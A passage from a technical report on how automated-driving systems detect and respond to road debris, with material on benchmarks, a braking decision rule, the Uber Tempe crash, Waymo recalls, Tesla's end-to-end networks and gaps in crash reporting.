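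The camera network did best within 50 metres and found almost nothing beyond 150. Errors in estimating distance are probably one reason. Between 50 and 150 metres, the best stereo network was wrong by an average of 8 metres, even though the truck's stereo cameras were 1.57 metres apart, and the best single-camera network was wrong by about 11. If an obstacle is 8 metres closer than the software estimates, a car at 75 mph has a quarter of a second less to react.

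Detectors that only draw boxes in the image avoid this problem because they don't have to place the object in space. Ewen and colleagues, most of whom work at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, trained one such detector, Telescope, on TruckDrive. It magnifies the distant part of the image before searching it. Its average precision was 39.7% for debris and 65.1% for cars. Grounding DINO, the text-prompted model, was trained on the same data and scored 59.1% for cars but only 2.4% for debris.

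Debris was one of the classes Telescope was trained to detect, so the result does not show how well it would detect an object outside those classes. TruckDrive also groups lost cargo with potholes and traffic cones, and cones are much easier to recognise than planks.

The magnification seems to have helped distant vehicles more than debris. Without it, the same network scored 45.1% for debris. Magnification raised the average for all classes from 29.2% to 32.6% beyond 250 metres, but lowered it from 69.2% to 60.8% within 50 metres. Much of the debris the network can find is therefore probably close to the truck.

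Ewen and colleagues do not report debris scores by distance, and their method of estimating distance would make such scores hard to interpret. The method assumes every piece of debris is 41 centimetres high, the average. A plank 15 centimetres high at 97 metres looks as tall as an average piece at 265 metres, so the plank would count as an object more than 250 metres away.

Manufacturers report much longer ranges for small objects, with less evidence. Mobileye says its imaging radar can identify potential hazards up to 230 metres away and reliably detect small, weakly reflecting objects at speeds up to 130 km/h. It gives no detection or false-alarm rates for either claim. Electro Optics' *Advanced lost cargo detection for safer autonomous driving* shows an infrared camera system from TriEye detecting a wooden pallet at 150 metres. A standard European pallet is about 14 centimetres high lying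 flat, so this may be very close to the case calculated here. But the evidence is one picture, which shows only that detection is possible under some conditions.

### TriO beyond 200 metres

Sykora and colleagues tested TriO, the occupancy network that learns from sensor data without class labels, at longer distances than most public datasets allow. They used 2,280 recordings from city streets and highways, labelled up to 350 metres ahead of the vehicle. They first trained the network further on hand-drawn boxes around vehicles, so the test measured detection of a familiar class. Waabi has not released the recordings.

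The table shows mean average precision, in per cent, for vehicles on a flat map.

| Network | All distances | Beyond 200 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriO | 60.5 | 42.6 |
| TriO without camera input | 60.5 | 42.2 |
| TriO without radar input | 57.7 | 34.5 |
| DIO, which uses only lidar | 58.0 | 36.2 |

Radar added 8.1 points beyond 200 metres but only 2.8 over all distances, probably because few lidar pulses come back from so far away. The camera made almost no difference.

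These results provide little evidence about debris. A car 1.5 metres tall at 200 metres looks as tall as a 15-centimetre object at 20 metres, and its metal body reflects radar well. A plank at 97 metres is much harder to detect than a car at twice the distance. Other long-range work has the same limitation. *CLOCs-R* (2026), which combines radar with cameras and lidar and reports results up to 200 metres, also starts with cars.

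### Sizes and distances without a public test

| Public dataset | Relevant objects | Distances | What the results leave out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost and Found | Obstacles at least 5 cm high | 5–110 m, mostly 10–70 m | Lidar, radar and highway driving |
| STU | Unexpected objects, typically under 1 m high | Scored to 50 m | Everything beyond 50 m |
| TruckDrive | Debris averaging 41 cm high, as a trained class | Labels to 400 m in 3D and 1,000 m in images | Separate debris scores by distance |

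None of these benchmarks measures how often an occupancy network finds unlisted objects 10 to 30 centimetres high between 50 and 150 metres away. A car at highway speed must detect debris at those distances to stop or steer round it. Lost and Found comes closest, but it tests cameras on streets and has few objects at the far end of its range. It also excludes objects lower than 5 centimetres, which Pinggera and colleagues treated as harmless. That is reasonable for a flat piece of wood, but less so for a thin steel part with a sharp edge.

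## From a detected obstacle to a decision to brake or steer

A planner can't decide whether to brake from an occupancy map alone, even a correct one, because a plastic bag, a cloud of steam and a steel ramp can fill the same voxels. TriO's extra output, which Sykora and colleagues designed to separate obstacles from drivable ground, can't distinguish a bag from a ramp, because both stick up from the road. Braking for everything isn't safe either, since a car that brakes hard for a bag on a highway may get hit from behind.

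### A rule for braking

A simple rule weighs the two possible mistakes against each other. If p is the probability that the object is real, H is the harm of hitting it and C is the cost of braking, the car should brake when:

p × H > C

C applies whether or not the object is real. The rule assumes that braking prevents the collision. If braking only slows the car, H is the part of the harm that braking prevents.

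For illustration, let hard braking in light traffic cost 1 unit, hitting a steel ramp 50 units and hitting a plastic bag 0.1. The network gives a probability of 0.3 in both cases:

- Ramp: 0.3 × 50 = 15, which is more than 1, so the car should brake.
- Bag: 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, which is less than 1, so it should drive on.

The car should brake for the ramp at any probability above 2%, but should not brake hard for the bag even if the bag is certainly there. An occupancy map supplies p but not H, which depends on what the object is, so the planner still needs some information about object type even though the occupancy network detects obstacles without classifying them. It doesn't need an exact name, but it does need to estimate roughly how heavy and hard the object is, and whether it is alive.

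If the software can't distinguish a bag from a ramp, it has to average over the two possibilities. With p still at 0.3, braking is worthwhile once the chance that the object is a ramp exceeds about 6.5%. A planner that follows the rule will therefore brake for many harmless objects it can't identify.

The potential harm from braking also varies. If a lorry is close behind and C rises to 10, hard braking for the ramp is justified only when p is above 20%. Easing off the accelerator is much less harmful, so a car can do that first while its sensors collect more evidence, although the delay uses up some of the distance it needs to stop. The harm from swerving depends mostly on what is in the next lane.

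The rule also needs accurate probabilities. If only 3 in 100 of the detections given a p of 0.3 are real objects, the car will brake far too readily. Suppressing braking to compensate reduces false alarms but makes the car react late more often, which is part of what happened in a fatal crash in 2018.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

An Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The vehicle, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 mph. Its developmental system did all the driving on mapped routes while a human operator supervised. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash.

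The NTSB used the system's data to reconstruct how the software detected and classified the pedestrian. The first detection came from radar and the later labels from lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
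| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was moving sideways. If a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software combined that history with a typical goal for the class, which for a vehicle or bicycle was to travel along its lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

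At 1.5 seconds, the system planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, it no longer could, and it began what Uber called action suppression, a one-second pause in which it held back braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB it had added the pause because of concerns about false alarms. The system didn't alert the operator when the pause began. By the time the pause ended, the software had calculated that it couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and began only a gradual slowdown before the car hit her at 39 mph.

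The pause made the crash worse, but the earlier prediction errors contributed more. Uber limited automated braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it could have stopped in time if it had started braking 2.5 seconds before impact, when it was still nearly 50 metres away. Starting 1.2 seconds before impact, under the same limits, would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph.

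Uber's system detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before impact, but its classification of her kept changing and never settled on "pedestrian". The fatal weakness was that its prediction of her path depended on that label. The collision warning reached the planner too late, and the planner's design delayed the response further. An occupancy network that predicts flow could have detected her sideways movement whatever the label was. After the crash, Uber made a simpler fix by changing the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only reduce the severity of a collision.

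### Poles, gates and floodwater

Waymo's taxis have no human driver to make up for a bad decision. On 21 May 2024, one of them hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix while pulling over at low speed. It carried no passengers, and nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software on 672 vehicles.

Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that together could lead to such a collision. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface. The perception system had given it a "low damage score". The pole was in the car's intended path, and the car would not have avoided anything else nearby.

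The report doesn't define the damage score, but it appears to play the role of H in the braking rule. If so, the car can drive into the pole even when p, the probability that the pole is there, is 1, because with H at 0.1 the product is far below the level that triggers braking. The software had scored the pole, so the car had detected it. The failure was in classification, in the broad sense of judging what kind of thing the pole was, and the planner used the result.

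Waymo updated the software and added hard road edges around poles to its maps. A mapped edge keeps the car away from a pole regardless of the damage score. This works only for permanent objects, because the map will not include debris such as a ramp that has just fallen off a lorry.

Waymo's May 2025 recall covered 1,212 vehicles and followed collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had asked Waymo about seven of these collisions, and Waymo told the agency about nine more. None caused an injury. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barrier "or how the Waymo ADS [automated driving system] responded to the detection". The public record therefore doesn't show whether detection or planning failed. The answer may differ between collisions, since a chain is thin enough for sensors to miss and a gate usually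 isn't. Waymo says that software released in November 2024 made such collisions significantly less likely, but it gives no rate.

A later case shows more clearly that a car can detect an obstacle and still make the wrong decision. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected potentially untraversable water and carried on at reduced speed. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted driving where and when such floods were likely, but didn't immediately correct the car's decision to continue.

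A planner may also have to choose between hazards, because swerving to avoid one obstacle can take the car somewhere more dangerous. In May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

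### When one network outputs the path

In all these cases, engineers divided the work into stages and had to decide what one stage would pass to the next. An end-to-end driving network removes most of the boundaries between stages, and engineers train it largely on recordings of human driving, so they no longer need to assign numbers to the harm of hitting a ramp or the drawbacks of braking. If drivers in the recordings brake for ramps and drive over bags, the network can learn to do the same.

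An end-to-end driving network may or may not keep an explicit list of obstacles. UniAD, one of the best-known designs, still contains detection, tracking, mapping and occupancy prediction, but trains them together for planning. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in October 2025, Elluswamy (2025) said that the system driving Tesla's cars no longer explicitly perceives vehicles or road boundaries. It takes video from seven or eight cameras, along with data such as the route and the car's speed, and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands.

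Elluswamy's main argument was that engineers can't write down what people want from a driver. To get past a large puddle, for example, a car may have to enter the oncoming lane. Whether it should depends on how bad the puddle is, whether anything is coming and how far ahead the car can see. A programmer would have to assign a weight to each of these, which is the same difficulty as choosing H and C. He also argued that the interface between perception and planning loses information, including how uncertain the perception is. The detector in the earlier example lost information this way when it discarded a truck whose class scores added up to 0.5.

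Occupancy remains as an extra output. Elluswamy said that the same network can predict three-dimensional occupancy, objects and traffic lights, and that learning to do so can help it predict the right controls. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (February 2026) explained that engineers can attach these outputs during training and detach them when the car drives. Engineers can use the outputs for debugging, or leave the network to do the equivalent reasoning internally.

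In a June 2026 talk with the same title, Elluswamy described the extra outputs as reasoning traces. If the car parks too close to another vehicle, engineers can use them to see whether the network misjudged the geometry. He presented this as a way to gain assurance about rare situations. But checking the traces after a mistake does not let the occupancy map overrule the network in time to prevent it. At ICCV, Elluswamy said that the control actions are the only output that matters in the car. Nothing in that description forces the occupancy output and the control actions to agree, so such a network could show a ramp correctly and still command the car to drive on.

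Collision checks have a clearer role in training. Tesla built a second network that generates video of what the cameras would see after each command, and it can train the driving network in this simulation. Elluswamy confirmed in February that collisions there lead to penalties, and said Tesla can use either a learned model or explicit checks. The driving network can learn from these penalties to avoid an object that few human drivers have met, but this depends on the simulator showing the object realistically and treating a steel ramp differently from a bag.

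### Rare objects are rare in the recordings too

An end-to-end network doesn't need labeled examples of steel ramps, but it still needs recordings of drivers responding to them, and these are scarce. Waymo searched about 6.4 million miles of its driving logs for all kinds of rare and difficult scenarios, of which debris was only one category, and after human review only about 0.03% of the driving qualified.

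Tesla relies on its large fleet to record rare situations. Elluswamy said in February that the cars can produce 500 years of driving data a day, from which the company picks out the unusual parts. One method, which he described at ICCV, compares what the network predicted with what happened. This works well for unlisted objects because, if a driver swerves where the network would have gone straight, the software can save the recording without identifying what was in the lane. But the method would probably miss an object that neither the driver nor the network reacted to.

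Even with these recordings, the network may learn to respond to the wrong cues. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of input is about two billion tokens, the units of data a network processes, which the network has to reduce to two commands. In his example, it might learn to brake because tree branches are moving. With debris, it might learn to follow the cars ahead as they change lanes, which fails when there are no cars ahead to follow.

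His strongest example was a video of a Tesla that began braking at about 4 m/s² when a car ahead started to spin, before that car hit a barrier and bounced back into the Tesla's lane. A planner that braked only for objects already in its path would have reacted later. The video shows that the approach can work in an unusual situation, but Tesla chose it, so it doesn't show how often the approach fails or how Tesla's cars perform on the road overall.

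Small objects can also disappear when a network compresses its images. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *GGDriver* that many planners reduce each camera image to a short summary and use that summary to judge every possible path. In their own network, one entry in the summary covers about 289 image patches, so a few patches showing an obstacle can easily get lost.

GGDriver proposes 64 paths from the summary, then projects a 3-metre-wide corridor along each one into the camera images and uses the full-resolution patches there to choose a path. This improved the planning scores of three networks. Using patches along the path also worked better than using the same number of random patches or all of them, so the benefit came from the choice of patches. The method requires no object classes, which makes it promising for debris. But each patch is 14 pixels high, and a 15-centimetre object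 at 97 metres covers only about 3 rows of pixels, so even the full-resolution patches contain little information about it.

### Waymo's test of rare scenarios

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released *WOD-E2E*, a dataset of 4,021 recordings of rare scenarios from Waymo's logs. Each recording lasts 20 seconds and includes images from eight cameras. They sorted the recordings into 11 categories. One of the three largest, "Foreign Object Debris", covers large boxes, glass and metal in the vehicle's path, as well as animals and flooded or badly damaged roads.

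For each test, human raters choose a critical moment and score three possible paths for the next five seconds on a scale of 0 to 10. They deduct 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more if a path has several faults.

The network then proposes its own path. It receives a rated path's full score if it stays close enough to that path. At 40 km/h or more, this means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. Outside those limits, the score falls quickly:

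score = rating × 0.1^(e − 1)

Here e is the larger of the two errors, each divided by its limit. If the network's path after three seconds is 1.5 metres to the side of a path rated 10, e is 1.5 and the score is about 3.2. The network's final score is its best score against any of the three rated paths, averaged over the two times, with a minimum of 4.

These rules make the test a loose measure of obstacle avoidance. If the best path clears a metal box by half a metre, a path 0.9 metres closer would hit the box and could still get full marks. The minimum score of 4 also limits the penalty for driving straight into the box. No car drives the proposed path, so the network can't correct the path as the obstacle gets closer.

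Raters pick a moment when the recorded vehicle has already begun to respond. Because the network receives that vehicle's recent speed and acceleration, it could continue braking without having detected the debris. Waymo also selected most of the scenarios using automatic labels from its existing detection and tracking software, so objects that this software missed are probably under-represented.

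The table shows overall scores on the hidden test set.

| System | Published | Reasons in language | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poutine | 2025 | Yes | 7.986 |
| DriveMA-4B | May 2026 | Short action phrases | 8.079 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with adaptive guidance | October 2026 | Yes | 8.135 |
| GGDriver | November 2026 | No | 8.110 |

The best score has risen by about 0.15 since 2025. The overall score is the average of the 11 categories, so a system could score a full point lower on debris and lose only 0.09 overall. Sun and colleagues publish separate scores for construction zones, intersections, pedestrians and cyclists, but not for debris. *DriveMA* (2026) gives a separate score for "Spotlight", a set of especially difficult scenarios that Waymo selected by hand. Its smaller model scored 7.251 there, compared with 8.060 overall, but neither score isolates how well the model avoids debris.

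### Driving models that reason in language

Some end-to-end networks build on language models and generate brief reasoning before they output a path. They could supply information that the braking rule needs but occupancy doesn't provide, such as how hard an obstacle is. A model trained on large amounts of text and images may be able to distinguish a soft mattress from a hard ramp, even if neither appears in its driving recordings.

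Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, tested how much such reasoning improves the driving. VLA stands for vision-language-action model. Theirs was Alpamayo 1.5, which builds its path in ten steps. At each step, they calculated the next adjustment with the written reasoning (v₁) and without it (v₀), then combined the two:

v = v₀ + w (v₁ − v₀)

A weight w of 0 removes the reasoning, 1 leaves the model unchanged, and a higher value strengthens the reasoning's effect. A small controller was also trained to choose the weight at each step. In 300 simulated 10-second scenes, a run passed if the car stayed on the road and caused no collision.

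| Use of the reasoning | Scenes passed | Collisions the car caused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removed | 243 | 21 |
| Normal | 252 | 13 |
| Weight chosen at each step | 262 | 7 |

The reasoning helped, but the model did better when the controller could reduce the reasoning's influence. In one scene, the text called for a lane change that the road didn't allow, and the unmodified model followed it. The comparison doesn't prove that a planner needs language, because Alpamayo had learned to drive with its reasoning and was bound to do somewhat worse without it. GGDriver scores almost as high on Waymo's test without using language.

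Written reasoning also takes time. Elluswamy said at ICCV that Tesla's network can reason at length when necessary, but that doing so for everything would be too slow.

Errors in the model's text would matter most for unfamiliar objects. Seo and Joa cite research in which fewer than half of a driving model's written explanations matched the scene. If the model describes a steel ramp as a plastic bag, the estimated harm in the earlier example drops from 50 to 0.1, and the car drives on.

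## Crashes and road tests since occupancy networks were introduced

The best evidence that carmakers have solved this problem would be a drop in collisions per kilometre with objects outside the detector's classes after they introduced occupancy networks. The comparison would need similar roads, because debris plays a larger part in crashes on Interstates than elsewhere. It would also need similarly attentive drivers, because a collision count leaves out objects the software missed but the driver avoided by taking over in time.

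No carmaker or regulator publishes how often cars with occupancy networks hit obstacles such as road debris and overturned trucks. Tesla publishes the average distance its cars travel between crashes, but doesn't break it down by what they hit. It has also replaced much of its other driving software since 2022, so a fall in the collision rate would not show how much the occupancy network had helped.

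The comparison also needs a lot of driving. The AAA Foundation estimated about 50,700 police-reported debris crashes a year in the United States, when Americans drove roughly 3 trillion miles a year. That is about one crash per 59 million miles. If crashes happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3:

n ≈ 3 / r = 3 × 59 million ≈ 180 million miles

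A system would therefore have to drive about 180 million miles without a debris crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no worse than human drivers'. No outside tester can drive that far. Based on Elluswamy's figure of 500 years of driving data a day, and assuming an average of 30 mph, Tesla's cars would cover the distance in a day or two, but driver assistance is on for only part of that driving.

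### Gaps in the US crash reports

The closest thing to a public record is the crash reports that NHTSA has required from carmakers since 2021. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers crashes in which Level 2 assistance was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. A carmaker must report such a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag went off, or the car struck a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. Debris crashes injure people about half as often as other crashes, so many of them probably don't meet these criteria.

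Carmakers don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel, so NHTSA publishes crash counts but not crash rates. It also warns that a carmaker with good data links to its cars may report more crashes because it learns of more of them.

A carmaker can also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential:

- the version of the driver-assistance feature
- whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for
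- the narrative of the crash

Tesla redacts the software version and the narrative in 99.9% of its crash reports, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*. The version would help to show whether the car had an occupancy network, and the narrative would usually identify the object.

The remaining fields do little to identify debris or overturned vehicles. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) lists the options for what the car hit that were in use until the agency changed the form in June 2025. They include passenger car, heavy truck, pedestrian, animal, "Pole / Tree" and "Other Fixed Object", but not debris or an overturned vehicle. An overturned truck would be recorded as a heavy truck, the same as an upright one. A ramp might be recorded as "Other, see Narrative", which doesn't identify it if the narrative is blacked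 out. Another field can record an earlier "traffic incident" on the road, but that one option covers crashes, disabled vehicles and spilled cargo.

In May 2025, a Tesla Model Y travelling at 65 mph with driver assistance on hit an "Other Fixed Object" in Los Banos, California, according to a copy of the record in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Nobody reported an injury. The road type is "unknown" and Tesla redacted the narrative, so the object could have been a ramp, a barrier or a signpost.

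In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla because the company had submitted many crash reports several months or more after the crashes. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

Other carmakers may not find out about a crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites an NTSB investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford learned of one two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other a month later when investigators contacted the company.

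More detail is available on robotaxis, which drive without a human driver and come under stricter reporting rules. Slides from NHTSA (2026) classify 144 frontal impacts by automated vehicles in crashes that involved only one driver. In 111 of them, or 77%, the vehicle hit a stationary or "other" object. The share is high partly because this type of crash excludes collisions with other moving vehicles. The slides have separate categories for downed debris, chains and cables, and automatic gate arms, so NHTSA can count such collisions when it has the details.

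Tesla has also released some narratives for its own robotaxis. One updated report, copied by Platform Aeronaut, describes an October 2025 incident in Austin involving the side mirror of a robotaxi passing a driveway at 18 mph and a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street. A flat map of free space handles this kind of overhanging object badly. Readers can tell that such an object was involved only because Tesla released the narrative, which weakens its case for keeping the others confidential.

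### The metal ramp, September 2025

The best-documented collision with debris is public because the people in the car were filming. Justin Demaree, who runs the YouTube channel Bearded Tesla Guy, and a friend set out from San Diego for Jacksonville, Florida, in a nearly new Model Y, hoping to cross the country on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) without taking over. About 60 miles into the trip, the car was travelling at roughly 75 mph when it hit a metal ramp lying on the highway, according to *Tesla Fan Attempts Coast-To-Coast FSD Drive* (Dnistran, 2025). The car did not brake or swerve, and the impact briefly threw it into the air but hurt nobody.

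The passenger had noticed the object well ahead and guessed it was roadkill. Carscoops puts the warning time at eight seconds and suggests the driver was waiting for the car to react. Electrek's *Tesla influencers tried Elon Musk’s coast-to-coast self-driving, crashed before 60 miles* (2025) reports that the driver didn't get his hands on the wheel until the last second.

At 75 mph, a car travels about 270 metres in eight seconds. This car needed about 97 metres to stop under firm braking, so it could have waited around five seconds before braking. If it had started braking when the passenger spotted the ramp, it would have needed to slow at only about 2.2 m/s², which is close to an ordinary stop at a traffic light.

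The two men drove on with a broken bracket on the front sway bar, a part of the suspension. At the next charging stop, the car did not charge normally. A Tesla service centre in Tucson, Arizona, estimated the repairs at $22,275.82, including about $17,000 for the battery, according to CleanTechnica's *Coast-to-Coast Tesla Full Self-Driving Trip*. Tesla replaced the battery under warranty because error codes showed that its cells were imbalanced before the crash, so the full estimate probably overstates the damage done by the ramp.

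Tesla may not have had to report this crash to NHTSA, because there were no injuries and none of these accounts mentions an air bag going off. A car can hit a steel object at highway speed and need a five-figure repair without the crash appearing in the federal data.

### Why the car didn't react

The software may not have detected the ramp at all, even though a passenger could see it for eight seconds. A person with good eyesight can make out details of about 8 centimetres at 270 metres, whereas one pixel of the example camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels covers about 13 centimetres. If the ramp was 15 centimetres high, it would have covered a single row of pixels at that distance. Two seconds before impact, it would have covered between four and five rows, and the car still did nothing. If the software missed the ramp completely, the network failed at short range as well.

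The software may instead have detected the ramp and treated it as harmless. The passenger made a similar mistake. Drivers often let a flat object pass between the wheels, and an end-to-end network trained on recordings of human driving could learn to do the same. In the braking rule, the probability p would have been high, but the estimate of the harm H would have been far too low. A class-agnostic occupancy map would not correct that estimate.

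Late detection is less likely to be the whole explanation. If the software had detected the ramp one second before impact and braked firmly half a second later, the car would have lost about 8 mph and its nose would have dipped visibly. The accounts agree that it didn't brake or swerve. Detection in the last half-second would have come too late to cause visible braking, but in practice that is almost the same as a miss.

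The video doesn't show whether the car failed to detect the ramp or detected it but misjudged it. Tesla could probably find out by running the recording through the same network with its occupancy output attached, which is how Elluswamy has said the company's engineers investigate errors. Tesla has not published such an analysis.

### Tesla's software and road debris

Besides the ramp, Full Self-Driving failed to avoid other debris in 2025. Edmunds' *Is Our Tesla Model Y's Full Self-Driving Tech Really Worth $8,000?* describes a 500-mile trip in a 2026 Model Y, about half of it with the system on. The system would not shift slightly within the lane to avoid roadkill, pieces of burst tyre or potholes. If the driver turned the wheel a little too far to avoid something, the whole system switched off.

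Jalopnik's *Tesla Influencers Attempt Coast-To-Coast FSD Trip. They Don't Make It Very Far* paraphrases Edmunds' finding by saying the car "refused to avoid debris in the road". Edmunds' own wording is weaker and concerns small movements within the lane. Edmunds doesn't report testing whether the car would brake or change lanes for a large object. Its finding fits either explanation of the ramp crash, since a car may stay in the middle of the lane because it hasn't detected an object or because it has learned to drive over such objects.

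InsideEVs describes an owner's test of an earlier version of Tesla's software, Full Self-Driving Beta 11, in which a Model S steered round a tyre that was lying flat or rolling. A few staged runs can't establish a success rate, but they show that the software could respond to an object that is not a typical class for object detectors.

Tesla's release notes for version 14.1, which went to the first customers in October 2025, list improved offsetting for road debris such as tyres, tree branches and boxes. Offsetting means moving sideways to pass an object, so this addresses Edmunds's complaint. The notes don't include a detection rate, range or speed. Moving over within the lane helps only when there is enough room beside the object. For a ramp in the middle of the lane, the car would have to change lanes or stop.

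Tesla's owner's manual, under *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, lists debris in the road and construction zones among the situations the system may not handle as intended. It also lists rare objects that protrude from vehicles, such as ramps, cargo and open doors.

Independent evidence on the newer software mostly concerns general driving. CCJ's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* covers a recent evaluation by the research firm AMCI Testing, which found improvement but still reported takeovers to avoid hazardous situations. Testers in such an evaluation encounter debris only by chance, so it can't show whether version 14 fixed the problem.

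Crash reports can't show it either while the software version is redacted. In October 2026, Lambert matched a fatal crash in New Jersey to one of Tesla's filings (*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, 2026). The filing confirms that driver assistance was engaged but doesn't explain why the car left its side of the road.

### Crashes in China

In 2022, an Xpeng P7 with driver assistance on reportedly ran into an overturned vehicle on a Chinese highway. Huawei had not yet begun to sell General Obstacle Detection, so the crash is an example of the original problem, not a test of the remedy.

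After a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on 29 March 2025, killing three people, Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data. The car was travelling at 116 km/h at night on an expressway in Anhui province, with driver assistance on. Roadworks had closed its carriageway, so traffic had to cross to the other side. The software warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car between two and four seconds before impact. The driver took over about a second after the warning, and the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h.

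The software did detect something. From 116 km/h, with half a second's delay and firm braking, a car needs about 90 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.8 seconds without braking. The warning came at about the last moment when even hard automatic braking could have prevented the crash, and it left a surprised human almost no time to react.

Xiaomi also said that the emergency braking in the crashed car's version, which had no lidar, did not respond to traffic cones, water-filled barriers, rocks or animals. Xiaomi had advertised a high-resolution occupancy network when it unveiled the SU7 in December 2023, but it is unclear how much of that technology the crashed car used. Even if the driver-assistance software mapped obstacles regardless of their class, the separate emergency braking still depended on the type of object.

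### The Dongchedi highway tests

Four months later, the ByteDance-backed car website Dongchedi published the largest public comparison of driver-assistance systems in dangerous situations. According to Driving Enthusiast's *EPIC FAIL* (2025), the testers closed 15 kilometres of highway and ran 36 cars through up to six scenarios, most of them with other vehicles driving nearby. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) describes the scenarios and many of the results. The 47% in the table comes from Luo's *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (2025).

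| Scenario | Some of the results |
| --- | --- |
| The car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped car | A Xiaomi SU7 braked, released the brakes, braked again and crashed |
| Roadworks block the lane | A Tesla Model X drove into the site |
| Roadworks at night, with a parked truck partly in the lane | 47% of cars passed |
| An unlit car stands across two lanes at night | Many cars failed, but both Teslas passed |
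| A car joins the highway and cuts across the lanes | A Tesla Model 3 passed |
| A dummy boar crosses the highway | Only the Model X avoided it |

In Dongchedi's driver-assistance test, cars passed 44 of 183 highway runs, or 24%, according to ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025). Luo reports that 15 models passed none. The pass rate in a separate set of urban scenarios was 44%.

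None of the six scenarios used an overturned truck or loose cargo. The unlit car across two lanes is the most similar to the trucks in Taiwan and Fontana because it is a familiar object at an unfamiliar angle. It was also in darkness, like the truck at Fontana. The boar scenario tests an object that many class lists omit, but the boar also moves suddenly. The Model 3 detected the boar but could not slow down enough, so a failure in this scenario doesn't necessarily mean that the software missed the animal.

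Both Teslas passed five of the six scenarios using only cameras. Cars with lidar also failed some scenarios. A Leapmotor C10 drove into the back of a truck at night. The Aito M9, which TechNode (2025) says had the latest version of Huawei's system, passed three scenarios. It failed the one with the truck at the roadworks, although a parked truck is not an unusual obstacle. The M7, a cheaper Aito, passed that scenario.

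The failures probably have several causes. Electrek reports that many cars tried to swerve first and then braked too late. Dongchedi's driver often remarked that the cars had been following too closely. Neither of these is a failure to detect an object. The Xiaomi's interrupted braking could have come from a detection that flickered or from a planner that changed its decision, and the video doesn't show which.

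Each car had only one attempt at each scenario, so the rankings are weak evidence. If the six scenarios were equally difficult, five passes out of six would be compatible with a true pass rate from 36% to over 99%, and three out of six with a rate from 12% to 88%. These ranges overlap so much that a repeat of the test could easily put an Aito ahead of a Tesla.

Critics also said that speeds and following distances had varied between models, and some alleged that people had interfered with the cars or blocked their sensors. Dongchedi maintained that conditions were standardised. The state broadcaster CCTV first presented the video as a joint project, then removed the mention of the partnership from its post. The critics' objections matter more for comparisons between brands than for the broader finding that, in mid-2025, many cars on sale could not reliably avoid a stationary obstacle at highway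 speed. That finding would be wrong only if uneven conditions had caused a great many of the 139 failures.

### Two Teslas that stopped on freeways

A system that brakes for anything solid could also brake for something that isn't there. Two deaths in October 2025 may have involved such false braking, but the public evidence doesn't show that they did.

On 6 October, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9:25 p.m. A lorry driver tried to avoid it but clipped its rear and pushed it into a second lorry. The Tesla's driver died. The Florida Highway Patrol said it did not know why the car had stopped. On 31 October, just after 3 a.m., a pickup truck ran into the back of another 2020 Model 3 on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and killed its driver.

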